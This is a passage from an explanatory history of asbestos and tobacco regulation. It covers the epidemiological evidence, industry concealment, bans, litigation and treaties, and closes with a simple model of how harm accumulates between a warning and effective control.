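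### The evidence on cancer

Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, published a study of one large asbestos factory in 1955. He followed 113 men who had worked in its dusty areas for at least 20 years. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected from national death rates. The study was small, but chance was very unlikely to explain so large a difference. All eleven men also had asbestosis. Doll noted that the danger seemed to be falling as fewer men had worked for long in the dusty conditions that existed before 1931.

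In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and two colleagues described 33 people with mesothelioma, most of them from the crocidolite mining district of South Africa's Northern Cape. All but one had probably been in contact with the mineral. Many had never worked in a mine, and some had only lived nearby or played on the waste heaps as children. The study had no comparison group, which would be a serious weakness if the disease were common, but most pathologists of the time saw very few mesotheliomas in a career. Five years later, Newhouse and Thompson included a comparison group in their study at a London hospital. About half of their mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, against about an eighth of other patients. Among the mesothelioma patients without such contact, nearly a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

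The study that changed opinion in the United States looked at insulation workers, whom the 1931 rules had left out. Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, used union membership lists to trace 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with between six and seven expected from ordinary death rates. Four had died of mesothelioma and 12 of asbestosis. Most experts had assumed these men were fairly safe because they worked with asbestos only on and off, often in half-open buildings.

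An earlier American survey shows how latency had supported that assumption. In 1946 a team that included the Harvard engineer Philip Drinker reported only three cases of asbestosis among 1,074 pipe coverers in naval shipyards and called the work relatively safe. About 95 percent of the men had done this work for less than ten years, so the survey came too early to find most of the disease they would develop.

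### What the companies knew

Many of the industry's internal letters became public only in the 1970s, when sick workers sued. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its larger rival Johns-Manville, about whether a trade magazine might print an article on asbestosis. Simpson wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

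A year later, a group of companies that included both firms began paying the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for animal experiments, on terms that let them approve anything it published. By 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung tumors in nine of eleven mice that had breathed asbestos dust. He thought the result needed checking because the strain might have been prone to tumors and he had no proper control group. After he died in 1946, the companies had the tumor findings removed before his results were published in 1951.

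Johns-Manville also withheld diagnoses from its workers. In 1949 its physician Kenneth Smith reported that X-rays at a Canadian site showed asbestosis in seven men who still felt well. The company had not told them, and Smith recommended saying nothing while they stayed in good health. In Britain, Turner & Newall tried to stop Doll from publishing his study of its factory.

Lawyers selected these papers to win cases, and the historian Peter Bartrip has argued that Turner & Newall behaved better than its critics say. Anyone could read Merewether's report after 1930, so secrecy cannot explain why governments did so little about asbestosis. Secrecy matters more for cancer, where the companies held back early evidence, and for individual workers, who might have left the job if they had known what their X-rays showed.

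### The Nordic, British and European bans

Denmark banned asbestos insulation in 1972, and Sweden restricted asbestos spraying and crocidolite over the next few years. Iceland banned all types in 1983 and Norway followed in 1984, both with exceptions. None of these countries had a large asbestos industry to protect.

Britain banned crocidolite and amosite in 1985 but let builders use chrysotile until November 1999. The European Union adopted a ban the same year and gave its members until January 1, 2005, to apply it, with an exemption for a few chemical plants.

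After France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada, then a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization. It argued that chrysotile could be used safely and that France could have protected its people by controlling the dust. The judges rejected the complaint in 2000, and again on appeal in 2001. They accepted that controls might work in a mine or factory but doubted that they could protect builders or householders who drilled into the material.

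### The American ban that failed and the one that stands

The EPA announced in 1979 that it planned to regulate asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on dangerous chemicals. In 1989, after reviewing more than a hundred studies, it issued a rule banning most asbestos products in three stages. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule in October 1991.

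The question in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991) was whether the EPA had gathered "substantial evidence" for this particular rule. The court did not dispute that asbestos kills, but for some products the EPA had no measurements of exposure and had used figures from similar products instead. The agency disclosed this method only after the public hearings, so nobody could challenge it in time.

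Cost was the larger issue. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, but the agency had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, for $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, less than many safety rules cost. But some products would have been far more expensive to ban. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at more than $40 million each, and the judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more Americans than bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. They also faulted the EPA for not establishing whether cars with substitute brake linings would crash more often.

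Some of these criticisms were fair, and a narrower rule might have survived. The court did let the agency keep its ban on products that had already gone off the market, in a separate decision that November (Environmental Law Reporter, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991). Rothschild (2024) found that after this defeat the EPA stopped trying to use the act to prohibit chemicals already in commerce, and that officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades about what had gone wrong. Congress dropped the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

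American asbestos consumption fell anyway, from a record 803,000 tons in 1973 to fewer than 50,000 in 1991, a decline Flanagan attributes to worries about health and legal liability. In 1973 the same Fifth Circuit had upheld an insulation worker's claim, and Gelman (2026) writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this case opened the modern era of asbestos lawsuits. Those lawsuits led Johns-Manville to file for bankruptcy in 1982. Lawsuits and substitutes therefore caused much of the decline that people might credit to regulation, but a lawsuit of this kind usually begins only after someone is ill.

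When the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos in 2024, the United States was consuming about 115 tons a year, all of it in plants that make chlorine. The rule stopped imports of raw fiber immediately. Most of the chlorine plants have until 2029 to switch to other materials, and the rest have until 2036. Asbestos gaskets may be used in the disposal of nuclear material until 2037.

In 2025 the Trump administration planned to reconsider the EPA's ban on chrysotile asbestos but dropped the plan within weeks, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that July. Chemical companies argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups wanted it to go further. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of their challenges because none of them had shown standing, meaning a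 concrete injury that entitled them to sue. Engelhardt (2026) noted in the opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, that the companies had devoted only a few lines of their opening brief to standing.

The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. This is some reason for caution, because another panel of the same court had recently struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026).

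### Who still mines and uses it

Flanagan estimates world asbestos production in 2025 at 960,000 tons: 310,000 from Russia, 250,000 each from Kazakhstan and China, and 150,000 from Brazil. He estimates world consumption at 930,000 tons, nearly 55 percent less than in 2000. Most asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. India, which relies on imports, is the largest buyer.

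The decline may be much smaller than reported. USGS's *Asbestos* (2025), the previous edition of the same summary, put Russian output at 600,000 tons a year. Laurie Kazan-Allen, who runs a campaign for a worldwide ban, asked about the sudden drop. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) reports an unnamed source's reply that newer data show Russian output at its usual level. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier figures better than a halving in one year does. With 600,000 tons from Russia, the world total for 2025 would be 1.25 million tons, about what the world has produced each year for a decade.

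Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. The state of Goiás, where the country's only producer operates, then passed a law letting it keep mining for five more years. The five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a plan for closing the mine, and they had not agreed on one by the end of September 2025.

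Most countries that use asbestos import it, so rules for exporters matter. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires exporters to have the importing country's informed consent before shipping any listed substance, but listing does not ban the substance. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing, but a single government can block the listing because it requires unanimity. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* names seven objectors at a later meeting, among them Russia, India and Zimbabwe. Canada had changed sides by then, and it banned asbestos at home in 2018.

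The most recent attempt, in May 2025, failed because six countries opposed it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). At the same meeting Kazakhstan, a leading exporter, proposed removing any item from the agenda after three meetings without agreement, saying this would avoid deadlock and save resources. Many governments replied that it would weaken the listing process without ending the paralysis, and campaign groups objected that it would reward countries for blocking (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, 2025). Some opponents suggested voting after three failed attempts instead. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for April 2027, 21 years after the parties agreed that it qualified for listing.

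### Asbestos left in buildings

A ban stops new asbestos from entering a country but leaves in place the roofs, pipes, ceilings and floor tiles that already contain it. In Britain, any building from before 2000 may contain asbestos. Asbestos cement holds its fibers fairly tightly until someone cuts or breaks it or it weathers. Sprayed coatings and old pipe insulation crumble much more easily. The people most at risk now are often electricians, plumbers, carpenters and demolition workers, who may drill into a panel without knowing it contains asbestos.

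Careless removal of asbestos can put far more fiber into the air than a sound panel would have released in years, so regulators often tell owners to keep a record of the material, check its condition and leave it alone until it deteriorates or someone needs to rebuild. This advice is more reasonable for a well-run office than for a school with no money for inspections. The 1986 American law on asbestos in schools covered more than 30,000 of them, and according to a 1988 ruling published by Justia, Congress never specified how the EPA should adapt its guidance to such different buildings. The 2024 ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

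Malaysia still allows imports of chrysotile asbestos, though the government stopped using it in new public schools and hospitals in 1999 and in all its buildings in 2005. In January 2026, unions and consumer groups called for a complete ban by 2027. CNA's *'Not rocket science'* (2026) reports that schools, factories and cheap apartments built from the 1950s to the 1980s probably contain asbestos, and that experts expect removing it to be slow and expensive. Poland, which banned asbestos in 1997, has set a 2032 deadline for removing what remains.

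## Tobacco: proof, denial and the long decline of smoking

Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, but hardly any have banned cigarettes. Bhutan banned their sale in 2004 but lifted the ban during the Covid pandemic. Other governments have taxed cigarettes, required warnings on packs and restricted where people may smoke. In Britain, the share of adults who smoke has fallen from nearly half in 1974 to about a tenth. Yet 1.2 billion people worldwide still use tobacco, according to the *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a summary from PAHO, the World Health Organization's Americas office. Smoking has no worldwide end date, unlike the use of leaded gasoline in ordinary cars.

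### How the cigarette became a mass product

Europeans took up tobacco in the 1500s, and for three centuries they mostly smoked it in pipes and cigars, chewed it or sniffed it. Lung cancer was so rare that by 1912 doctors had reported only 374 cases, according to *Chemoprevention of Lung Cancer*. They surely missed others, since few hospitals could take a good chest X-ray at the time.

In the nineteenth century, American farmers began drying tobacco leaves with heat in closed barns, which made the smoke milder and slightly acidic. The lining of the mouth absorbs nicotine from cigar smoke, which is usually alkaline, but absorbs much less from acidic smoke. Cigarette smokers must therefore inhale to get the drug, and the milder smoke makes inhaling bearable.

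Cigarettes were still expensive because a skilled worker could roll only about 3,000 a day. James Bonsack patented a machine in 1881 that made about 120,000 in ten hours. James Duke, a North Carolina manufacturer, adopted it, cut his prices and spent heavily on advertising. Americans smoked about 50 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and more than 4,000 in 1963. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, also attributes the increase to wartime customs and to advertisements that sometimes presented smoking as healthy.

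Nicotine reaches the brain within about 20 seconds of a puff. It binds to the receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal, and causes the release of dopamine, which reinforces the behavior that produced it. A regular smoker's brain grows extra receptors. Since the body clears half of its nicotine in about two hours, a smoker who goes without soon becomes irritable and restless. The next cigarette relieves the discomfort, and smokers can easily mistake that relief for a benefit.

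About 40 percent of smokers in Great Britain smoke within half an hour of waking, and 52 percent intend to quit, according to the British charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). Around 83 percent of smokers start in their teens, according to the NHS guide *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). These figures weaken the argument that smokers are simply adults who have accepted a risk.

### What the smoke does to the body

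Nicotine keeps people smoking, but other substances in the smoke do most of the damage. Burning tobacco produces thousands of chemicals, and about 70 of them can cause cancer. One is benzo[a]pyrene, which is also found in soot. Enzymes alter it so that it can dissolve in water and leave the body, but one altered form sticks to DNA. If a cell copies its DNA before repairing the damage, it may put in the wrong letter. Researchers who compared thousands of tumors in 2016 estimated that smoking a pack a day for a year causes about 150 mutations in each lung cell.

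Most of these mutations are harmless, and as with asbestos, a cell usually takes decades to acquire the several that make it cancerous. *This is not a pipe*, a short review, puts the lung cancer epidemic about 25 years after the spread of cigarettes.

Smoke affects the heart much sooner. Some of its chemicals make the blood clot more easily and injure the lining of the arteries, where fatty deposits then build up. Carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen in red blood cells, while nicotine makes the heart beat faster and need more oxygen. If a clot blocks a narrowed artery, part of the heart muscle dies. The tendency to clot fades soon after a smoker quits, so the risk of a heart attack falls much faster than the risk of cancer.

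### Comparing people with and without lung cancer

Lung cancer increased sixfold among British men over 45 between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*. Some doctors thought they had only become better at diagnosing it. Others blamed car exhaust, road tar, the poison gas of the First World War or the influenza of 1918. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* traces suspicion of tobacco to 1898, when the medical student Herman Rothmann blamed tobacco dust. Isaac Adler, a New York physician, listed tobacco as a possible cause in 1912.

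In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, tested whether smoking caused lung cancer with a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. He sent questionnaires to the relatives of men who had died of lung cancer, and compared 86 of these men with 86 healthy men of about the same age. Only 3 of the men who had died were nonsmokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men, and 25 had smoked extremely heavily, compared with 4 of the healthy men. Müller concluded that tobacco was the most important cause of the increase in lung cancer.

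Müller's paper is the strongest candidate for the early warning about cigarettes. Fritz Lickint, another German doctor, had suspected tobacco since 1929 but had no control group. In 1938 Raymond Pearl, a Johns Hopkins biologist, reported from the records of nearly 7,000 men that heavy smokers died younger, but he did not say of what. Müller's method had a weakness too, because grieving relatives may have remembered the dead men's smoking differently from how healthy men described their own. A second German study found much the same in 1943. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that few English-speaking scientists cited either German study until much later, partly because of the war.

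In May 1950, Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St. Louis, and the surgeon Evarts Graham published a much larger American study, of 684 patients with lung cancer. Of the 605 men with the more common types of the disease, 96.5 percent had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 percent of male hospital patients without cancer. Graham, a heavy smoker, had doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He quit, but died of the disease in 1957.

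Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published their results that September, five years before Doll's asbestos study. Doll had no medical training in cancer. According to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005), Hill had hired him for his thoroughness in tracing the men in an earlier survey of stomach ulcers. The two at first suspected tarmac or car fumes (*Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*).

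Their interviewers questioned 709 lung-cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 other patients, each matched to one of the first group by sex, age and hospital. Among the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers and 2 were not. Among the 649 other men, 622 were smokers and 27 were not. Statisticians summarize such results with an odds ratio:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease, the odds ratio is roughly the factor by which smoking multiplies the risk. The figure of 14 was very uncertain because only two of the cancer patients were nonsmokers, but chance could not plausibly explain the whole difference.

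The interviewers might have pressed harder for a history of smoking when they believed that a patient had lung cancer. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have the disease. Their smoking histories resembled those of the comparison group, so the interviewers' beliefs had not produced the link between smoking and lung cancer.

### Following the British doctors

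Case-control studies depend on people's memories and on a fair comparison group. A cohort study avoids the problem of memory by recording people's habits while they are healthy and then following them to see what happens. In October 1951, Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor in Britain and received usable answers from 40,701 of them. Doctors had to stay on a public register, so the researchers could trace nearly all of them and learn how they died.

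By 1956, lung cancer was killing 0.07 of every 1,000 male nonsmokers over 35 each year, compared with 1.66 of every 1,000 men who smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day. The heavy smokers' rate was about 24 times as high, and lighter smokers fell in between. A large American cohort gave similar results and also showed that heart disease accounted for more of the extra deaths among smokers than lung cancer did. Smoking multiplies the risk of heart disease far less than the risk of lung cancer, but heart disease is so common that the smaller increase kills more people.

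Researchers followed the doctors for 50 years. The men who kept smoking died about ten years younger on average than those who never smoked. Those who quit at 60 regained about three of those years, and those who quit at 30 regained nearly all of them.

*Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* gives 1954 as the year scientists considered the link between smoking and cancer proven. That is a little early, since several prominent statisticians still rejected the link then.

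### Fisher's common cause

Ronald Fisher had invented many of the methods that medical statisticians used, including the randomized experiment. In 1957 and 1958 he objected that nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. He suggested that a gene might make some people both enjoy cigarettes and develop lung cancer. Smoking and cancer would then occur together even if cigarettes were harmless.

Fisher offered evidence from German twins, whose smoking habits matched in 33 of 51 identical pairs but only 11 of 31 non-identical pairs. This suggested that genes influence smoking, which is true. He also pointed out that the lung-cancer patients in Doll and Hill's first study were slightly less likely than the other smokers to say that they inhaled. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco companies, but neither fact shows that he was wrong.

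Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues gave the best reply in 1959. Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry it and *n* the share of nonsmokers. Smokers will then appear to have a higher risk by this factor:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*n*)

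If the gene multiplies the risk by 10, and half of smokers but only a tenth of nonsmokers carry it, the ratio of smokers' lung cancer rate to nonsmokers' would be 5.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.9. A stronger gene would give a larger ratio, but never one larger than *s* ÷ *n*, because even if every lung cancer occurred in a carrier, the disease would be only as much more common among smokers as the gene is. The ratio can't exceed *k* either.

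The seven cohort studies available by 1964 gave a combined lung cancer risk ratio of 10.8 for smokers compared with nonsmokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. To explain that ratio, Fisher's gene would have to be at least 10.8 times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers and, by itself, multiply the risk at least 10.8 times. For the heaviest smokers among the British doctors, both minimums would be about 24. Cornfield and his colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested", as quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*.

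This argument makes a hidden cause very unlikely but not impossible, and other evidence also counted against it. Genes do not change enough in fifteen years to make a cancer six times as common. People who quit had less lung cancer than people who kept smoking, so the gene would also have to make its carriers unable to quit. Larger studies found higher death rates among smokers who inhaled, contrary to the early result Fisher had stressed.

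In a Nordic study published in 2017, researchers tested his idea on pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had smoked. The smoker was about five times as likely as the other twin to develop lung cancer, with a wide margin of error, even though they had the same genes.

Fisher was right about one thing, that some genes are linked to both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008 three groups of geneticists found a common variant in a nicotine receptor gene that makes smokers smoke more and is also more frequent in people with lung cancer. Each copy raises the odds of the disease by about 30 percent, which is far too little to replace smoking as the explanation.

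### The companies' campaign of 1953 and 1954

In late 1953, Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the shaved backs of mice and that 44 percent had developed skin cancer. Magazines covered the story and tobacco shares fell. In mid-December the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and asked John W. Hill, the head of a leading public-relations firm, for help.

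Hill persuaded the tobacco companies to support research instead of attacking it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

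In January 1954 it was fair to say that scientists disagreed, because the first results from the study of British doctors were still five months away. The tobacco companies kept saying this long after it had stopped being fair. Philip Morris, which had become the largest of them, did not publicly acknowledge the scientific consensus until 1999.

The committee chose Clarence Little, a geneticist who thought that cancer was mainly hereditary, as its scientific director. His deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the scientific director of a similar foundation for the sugar industry (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*). Over four decades, the committee and its successor gave more than a thousand scientists nearly $300 million. Much of the money went to respectable work on the biology of cancer, but little of it went to testing whether cigarettes caused the disease. The aim was to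 create doubt, which a 1969 memo at the company Brown & Williamson called "our product."

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

The companies also sold filter cigarettes to worried smokers. Filter brands had about 1 percent of the American market in the early 1950s and half of it by 1960. The maker of one brand, Kent, advertised it as offering the greatest health protection in cigarette history. From 1952 to 1956, Kent's filter contained crocidolite, the most dangerous type of asbestos, and workers who made the filters later died of mesothelioma.

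From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission had cigarettes tested on a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers learned to lower the tar readings with tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. They sold these cigarettes as "light" or "low tar".

People smoke differently from the machine because a regular smoker needs a certain amount of nicotine to avoid withdrawal. Smokers get it from a diluted cigarette by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, inhaling more deeply or smoking more cigarettes. Many also covered the holes with their lips or fingers without knowing it. In 1975 researchers at Philip Morris found that Marlboro Lights smokers took in about as much smoke as smokers of ordinary Marlboros, but the company went on selling the cigarettes as lights for another 35 years.

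Government scientists had encouraged the search for a safer cigarette. The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its own program because it assumed they wanted to sell a safer product and knew how to make one. In 2001 the institute concluded that decades of design changes had not clearly reduced disease. Smokers who switched to light cigarettes when they might have quit were probably worse off. In 2009 Congress passed a law that banned words such as "light" and "mild" from packs starting in 2010.

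### Official reports and the first laws

The British health minister, Iain Macleod, told Parliament in February 1954 that there was an established relationship between smoking and lung cancer. He chain-smoked through the press conference, and he took little action afterwards. The Royal College of Physicians, the senior doctors' body in England, published a report, *Smoking and Health*, in March 1962. It recommended higher taxes, limits on advertising and on smoking in public places, and better education.

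Britain banned cigarette advertisements from television in 1965 but left most other advertising to voluntary agreements with the companies until 2003, 41 years after the doctors' report. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a company planning document from 1989 shows that the industry knew these agreements did not work and supported them because they held off binding laws. The industry also paid for advice against advertising bans. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* examines two reports from the 1980s that appeared under the name of J. J. Boddewyn, a professor of marketing. He later wrote in a journal, "I am biased," but he did not mention his ties to the industry in the reports.

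In the United States, Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed ten experts, about half of them smokers, after letting the tobacco companies veto any name on the list. The committee reviewed the seven cohort studies and 25 case-control studies, nearly all of which agreed. It set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's employees, because people well enough to hold a job are healthier than the general population and the company had not recorded which employees smoked. In January 1964 the committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. It called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, a judgment that another surgeon general reversed in 1988.

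From 1966, a US law required cigarette packs to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also stopped states from requiring a stronger warning, which suited the companies. Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971, and the companies moved their advertising money to magazines, billboards and sports.

Measures that affected smokers' daily lives probably did more. In wealthy countries, a 10 percent rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4 percent, and young people respond most. Smoke-free laws spread after researchers showed that smoke harms other people too. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that, among more than 91,000 nonsmoking Japanese wives, those whose husbands smoked heavily died of lung cancer about twice as often as those with nonsmoking husbands. After that, it was much harder to defend smoking at work as a private choice.

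Ireland made all workplaces smoke-free in 2004, including pubs. Britain followed in 2006 and 2007, then banned smoking in cars with children in 2015 and required plain packs in 2017 (Bangla Mirror News' *Vapers overtake smokers for first time in Britain* (2025)). Fortune (2026) credits the American decline to a similar mix of taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education and changing social norms. Governments introduced these measures at overlapping times, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

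### The lawsuits and the company files

Smokers and their families began suing the American companies in 1954, but for four decades the companies paid them nothing. The companies argued that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused the illness, and also that everyone knew the risk and smokers had accepted it. These arguments are hard to reconcile, but juries accepted one or the other, and the companies could afford to litigate for longer than almost any family.

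In 1994 someone sent Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, several thousand pages of documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. He and his colleagues published their analysis in 1995. In one of the documents, a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Yet in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

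State governments were also harder to beat in court than individual smokers. They sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and the companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke. Four states settled separately, and the Minnesota case forced the companies to open millions of pages of their files. In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising and to close their research council. They raised prices to cover the payments, and the higher prices reduced smoking. But the states spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking, and since the payments depend on cigarette sales, they now lose income when people quit.

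The federal government sued the tobacco companies separately under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organized crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke, light cigarettes and the industry's marketing to young people. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them hand over past profits. She ordered them to publish corrections instead, and the first ones appeared in November 2017, after years of appeals.

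The files are unusually good evidence because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. Lawyers and critics have chosen which ones to quote, as in the asbestos cases, but anyone can now search the rest.

### The WHO convention and who still smokes

WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and WHO (2025) counts 182 countries and the European Union as parties. The parties agree to tax tobacco, require large warnings, protect people from smoke indoors, ban advertising as far as their constitutions allow, and keep the industry from shaping their health policies. The treaty has no penalties and does not require anyone to stop selling cigarettes to adults. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Indonesia has not signed.

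In 1948, 82 percent of British men smoked some form of tobacco. Government surveys began in 1974, when 45.6 percent of adults in Great Britain smoked cigarettes. The rate for the United Kingdom fell to a record low of 9.8 percent in 2025, or about 4.9 million adults, according to Tobacco Reporter's *UK Smoking Rate Falls as Vaping Remains More Common* (2026). In the United States, the rate fell from 42.4 percent in 1965 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026)) to 9.1 percent in 2025, a preliminary figure from Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*. Federal agencies still collect the data but have largely stopped analyzing them or advising on policy, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so the American decline may get less support from now on.

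Smoking rates vary widely around these averages. In the United Kingdom, 16.9 percent of people in routine and manual jobs smoke, compared with 5.9 percent in managerial and professional ones. ASH puts the rate among English adults with serious mental illness at about 40 percent. Educated people tended to quit first, so smoking is now concentrated among people who have less money and find it harder to stop.

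Smoking rates differ even more between countries. About 8 percent of Australians smoke, compared with 22.7 percent of people in China and 30.2 percent in Indonesia (Health Policy Watch). China's government owns the company that makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, so it earns money from cigarette sales. In South-East Asia, tobacco use among men fell by nearly half, from 70 percent in 2000 to 37 percent in 2024. In Africa, the rate is low and falling, but the number of users is growing with the population. WHO lists 12 countries where the rate itself is rising.

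The number of tobacco users worldwide fell by only 13 percent, from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, while the share of people using tobacco fell much further. Tobacco therefore appears closer to being under control when measured by the share of people who use it than by the number.

### Britain's generational sales ban

The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in the United Kingdom on April 29, 2026 (UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026)). From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, so the minimum age for buying cigarettes will in effect rise by one year every year. The law punishes sellers and adults who buy for someone too young, but smoking stays legal, and older smokers can keep buying cigarettes for life.

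The generational ban does not cover vapes (electronic cigarettes), which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine. Because they burn no tobacco, they expose users to far fewer poisons than cigarettes do, though nobody yet knows their long-term effects. More people in Great Britain now vape than smoke, 5.4 million against 4.8 million. Trials show that vapes help people quit, and the vaping industry credits its products with much of the fall in smoking, but smoking was falling long before vapes went on sale, and some of the new users never smoked. On October 29, 2026, the government extended the ban on sales to under-18s to cover nicotine-free vapes and nicotine pouches, and it plans to ban advertising for all these products from June 2027 (Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026)).

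The generational ban is designed to work slowly. According to Rigley's *Last generation of smokers*, government modelers expect the number of smokers to fall from about 5.5 million in 2023 to about 700,000 in 2056 and fewer than 1,000 by the end of the century. The modelers have to assume that shops will obey the law, smugglers will not replace them, and no later Parliament will repeal the ban. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, before it had prevented any sales.

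## How harm builds up between warning and control

Britain's generational sales ban will take decades to work, and many people will die of smoking in the meantime. Any slow measure has a cost of this kind, and a little arithmetic shows how large it can become. In each year between a warning and effective control, people use a certain amount of the product, and each unit of use does a certain amount of harm. Multiplying the two and adding up the years gives the harm done during the delay:

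harm = (*U*₁ × *h*₁) + (*U*₂ × *h*₂) + … + (*U*ₙ × *h*ₙ)

*U*₁ is the amount people use in the first year after the warning, *h*₁ is the harm each unit eventually causes, and *n* is the lag in years. For asbestos, *U* could be in tons and *h* in deaths per ton.

Doubling the lag between warning and control doubles the harm if use stays level, and more than doubles it if use is growing, because use is highest at the end of the lag. Cigarette smoking per American adult grew by about 7 percent a year from 1900 to 1963, a rate that doubles use about every ten years.

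### When the disease takes 30 years to appear

Suppose use of a product grows by 7 percent a year, and everyone it makes ill becomes ill exactly 30 years after exposure. Call the first year's exposure one unit. The first patients appear 30 years later, when yearly exposure has reached 1.07³⁰, or about 7.6 units, and total exposure, including that year's, is about 102 units. Doctors have therefore seen only about 1 percent of the disease that exposure so far will cause.

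Now suppose the government bans the product at the end of year 30 and everybody obeys. The number of new patients still rises every year until year 60, when the people who breathed or swallowed the product in year 30 fall ill. That year has 7.6 times as many new patients as the first year in which anyone fell ill. Anyone who judged the ban by the number of new patients would think for three decades that it had failed.

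If the government instead argues about the evidence for 20 more years while use keeps growing, total exposure reaches about 436 units, and more than three-quarters of the eventual disease comes from exposure after the first patients appeared. The result depends heavily on growth. If use had leveled off in year 30, total exposure would be about 254 units, and three-fifths of it would come from the 20 years of argument.

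Real diseases don't follow the example exactly. Asbestos diseases take much longer to appear in some people than in others, so an alert doctor may see a few early cases well before most of the others. Smokers who quit lose much of their extra risk of a heart attack fairly soon, so the period of harm after control is shorter for tobacco than the example suggests. Lead harms a child's brain without a long delay, but nobody can see a loss of four IQ points in one child, so the harm stayed hidden until researchers compared large groups of children.

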